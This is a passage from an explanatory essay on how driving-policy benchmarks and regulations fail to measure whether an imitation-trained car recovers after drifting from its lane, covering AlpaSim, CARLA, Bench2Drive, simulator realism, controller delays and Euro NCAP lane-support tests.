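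Changing which events count toward the score can also reverse a ranking. In the Qwen-Drive comparison, DriveWAM had close encounters in 56% of drives but caused only 5% of them under AlpaSim's rules. When only the encounters it caused counted, DriveWAM scored 0.53, ahead of Alpamayo 1.5's 0.45, although it completed just 35% of the route. When every event counted, DriveWAM scored 0.10 and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 0.23.

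### How a total score hides recovery

Suppose a policy leaves the expert corridor n times per kilometre and returns safely from a share r of those departures. If every other departure ends in an event, and nothing else causes one, then

distance between events = 1 / (n × (1 − r))

A score of 1.50 could come from a car that leaves the corridor once every 1.5 km and never returns, or from one that leaves every 150 m and returns nine times out of ten. The two cars need different remedies, but the score doesn't distinguish between them.

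The challenge's score has the same limitation. The drives below all cover at least 80% of the human's distance, except where a failure ends them early:

| What the car does | Challenge score |
|---|---|
| Stays within 20 cm of the lane centre | 1 |
| Drifts 1.5 m into an empty lane and returns in three seconds | 1 |
| Drifts 1.5 m into an empty lane and stays there | 1 |
| Puts a wheel over the road edge but is already steering back | 0 |
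| Drives straight off the road | 0 |

Even the half-degree car could get a full score on a wide, empty road, because after 20 seconds it would be 3.5 m off course, still inside the 4 m limit. On a narrow road, it would leave the road and score zero. Neither score would show whether the car could have got back on course.

Bench2Drive's success rate has a similar limitation. It counts the routes a car completes without a serious infraction, so a car that wanders within its lane and recovers can succeed just like a car that stays steady.

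### What a test would have to record

Four measurements would separate these cases:

- **Size of departure:** the largest distance from the lane centre and the largest heading error. The human's path is a poor reference, because a car that sensibly chooses another lane would appear to have drifted.
- **Return rate:** the share of departures after which the car comes back to its lane and stays there for several seconds.
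- **Time to return:** how long each recovery takes.
- **Harm on the way:** the smallest gap to other road users, any crossing of a lane line or road edge, and the sharpest sideways acceleration.

The test would also have to keep running after a departure. A car that starts 1.5 m from the lane centre and reduces its offset exponentially at a rate of 0.5 per second needs 3.6 seconds to get within 25 cm. If it leaves its path two seconds before the drive ends, the test should record the outcome as unknown. Counting it as a failure would make the policy look worse than it is, while leaving it out would favour policies that return quickly or not at all.

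A policy that rarely drifts also produces few departures from which to measure recovery. If a car recovers from 18 of 20 departures, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Testers can create more cases with displaced starts and use ordinary drives to estimate how often each kind of departure happens.

None of the four platforms includes the return rate or the time to return in its main results. All of them track the car's position throughout the drive, so a researcher could calculate both from a complete record.

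AlpaSim already reports a useful measure, the car's greatest distance from the human's path. In *Grounding What Shapes the Plan*, this distance averaged 2.8 m for Alpamayo 2 Super and 2.5 m for GroundAct, the paper's own model. But it doesn't show whether the car recovered, because a car that drifts 2.8 m and returns has the same maximum as one that stays there.

The number also depends on when the measurement stops. *FlashDrive* (2026), a paper on making driving models run faster, reports a maximum distance of 20.0 m for the original model and 22.4 m for the faster version on 100 AlpaSim clips. Distances that large are very unlikely to appear under the default protocol described in *Grounding What Shapes the Plan*, which stops measuring at the first collision, road departure or deviation of 4 m. Stopping there also makes it impossible to see whether a car that left the road would have returned.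 CARLA's standard route test lets a car stray up to 30 m from its route before ending the drive.

### Images away from the recorded path

The 4 m limit is useful in practice because reconstructed images become less reliable where the recording car never went. RAD stopped its training drives at 2 m for this reason. In a closed-loop test, a blurred kerb can cause a steering error that takes the car further from the recorded path, where the next image may be blurrier still. The policy then appears unable to recover, even if it would have coped with a real camera image.

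CARLA avoids this problem because its game engine can render the view from the verge just as well as from mid-lane, so it can test much larger departures. But all its images look artificial, and a policy may respond differently to real grass or worn paint. Reconstructions therefore seem better suited to small departures on real streets, and CARLA to large ones.

Moving other vehicles realistically is also difficult. Li, Ni and colleagues (2026) explain in *DecoupleGS* that many reconstructions store lighting together with the shape and appearance of objects. If the simulator moves a recorded car, the car's shading and reflections may no longer match the street. *DecoupleGS* separates movable vehicles from the fixed background and adjusts the lighting. This should make it easier to show traffic responding to a car that has drifted, instead of repeating what it did around the human driver.

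The organisers also planned to switch on a diffusion model called Harmonizer for the PAI-AV finals in AlpaSim, after leaving it off in the initial runs. If Harmonizer noticeably alters the images, the same policy could recover better or worse in the finals than in the initial runs.

### Traffic that doesn't respond

Replayed traffic causes the same problem in tests as in training, because a recorded vehicle can drive into a car that is returning to its lane slowly but safely. AlpaSim partly addresses this by counting front and side impacts against the tested car but not rear impacts, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026). But under the protocol in *Grounding What Shapes the Plan*, any collision ends the measurement. A car hit from behind during a recovery is therefore not penalized, but whether it would have returned to its lane remains unknown.

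If simulated drivers always make room, a car can wrongly pass the test by forcing its way in. A thorough test would repeat each recovery with replayed traffic and with several kinds of simulated drivers that react to the car.

### Controllers and delays

The controller that follows the policy's plan can also cause a recovery to fail. When Gao and colleagues passed Lao Siji's raw plans to AlpaSim's controller, the car spun in 32 of the 433 scenes. The controller was set up to match the planned positions, with no penalty for steering too hard, so when a plan required more braking than the car could manage, it steered instead. When the team placed its own speed and path rules between the policy and the controller, no car spun, and the average score rose from 0.785 to 0.908. Tests that compare how well policies recover should therefore keep this layer fixed.

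Delay can also make recovery unstable. The two-second return rule from the DAgger example brings the car back with almost no overshoot if it acts without delay. If its measurements are late by a fixed time, it is stable only when that delay is below about 0.58 seconds. With a longer delay, the car swings from side to side, and each swing is wider than the last.

Some driving models are slower than that. GroundAct takes an average of 1.10 seconds to produce a plan on one graphics processor, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 22 m. A simulator that pauses until the plan is ready hides this delay and can show a smooth recovery that the car could not repeat on the road. A fast low-level controller can help by tracking the car's motion between plans, but it can't detect that the last plan misplaced the lane. The AlpaSim challenge's target of ten plans a second discourages such slow systems.

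### Measured differences from real driving

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) write in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a simulator can give false confidence by missing failures that occur on the road, or raise false alarms by producing failures that don't. In recovery tests, unusually clear lane lines could hide a real failure, and a badly rendered verge could cause a false one.

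Their survey covers 235 studies that measure or try to reduce this gap. Only 61 of them, about a quarter, report more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. This is a serious shortage because better-looking simulated images don't guarantee that a car will pass or fail the same tests on the road as in simulation. To validate a recovery test, researchers would need to start a simulated car and a real one from the same displaced position and compare their behaviour.

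A small-scale experiment comes close to that design, though without displaced starts. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a model car with a camera and a depth sensor, along with a digital copy of the car and its indoor tracks. They tested two driving systems, one of them end-to-end, in four ways:

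- Everything was simulated.
- The real car moved, but the driving system received simulated sensor data.
- The real car moved and used its own sensors, with virtual obstacles added to their data.
- Both the car and the obstacles were real.

The fully simulated tests showed less variation than the real ones because the simulated car moved too predictably. Using a real car's motion fixed much of that problem, but the simulated sensor data still differed from real data, which affected driving more than the differences in motion did. Tests that added virtual obstacles to real sensor data came closest to the fully real tests.

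These results come from a model car on indoor tracks, so the size of each effect may not carry over to a road car. But the mixed method looks well suited to recovery tests, because a real car could return to its lane on a closed track while its camera images showed a virtual lorry alongside, with no risk of hitting a real one.

### Displacing a car on the road

The VISTA trial, which included an imitation-trained policy, remains the clearest road test of recovery. No later road trial is known to have deliberately displaced an imitation-trained car. Kelly and colleagues also tested cloned policies on a real car, but they counted collisions and road departures during ordinary runs.

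Normal road testing reveals little about recovery from larger drifts because a safety driver will usually take over first. Developers sometimes simulate what would have happened if the driver had left the software in control. This can show whether the car would have recovered, but the result depends on the simulator's images, traffic and vehicle model.

The official procedure closest to a recovery test is the lane-support test by Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe. In the basic lane-keeping test of the protocol used up to 2025, the tester drives at 72 km/h and steers the car towards a lane line at sideways speeds of 0.2 to 0.5 m/s, increasing in steps of 0.1 m/s. The system must stop the car from crossing the inner edge of the line by more than 0.3 m.

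The half-degree car travels at the same speed but drifts at 0.17 m/s, slightly slower than the drift in the gentlest of these tests. The procedure also applies to driver-assistance systems whether or not they learned by imitation. The test ends soon after the system turns the car back. The car doesn't have to reach the middle of its lane or stay there, so it could still pass if it then weaved across to the other side.

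UN rules on automated driving put more emphasis on staying in the lane. Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires an active system to keep the car within its lane markings. The newer UN regulation on automated driving systems relies largely on a safety case, the manufacturer's evidence-based argument that its system is safe, along with audits and tests. Neither regulation appears to require a test that places the car off its path and makes it return.

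Testers could fill this gap on a test track with a modest change to the Euro NCAP procedure, which ends the run when the car turns back. They could leave the policy in control for another ten seconds and record how far the car strayed, whether it settled in its lane, how long that took and how close it came to anything on the way.
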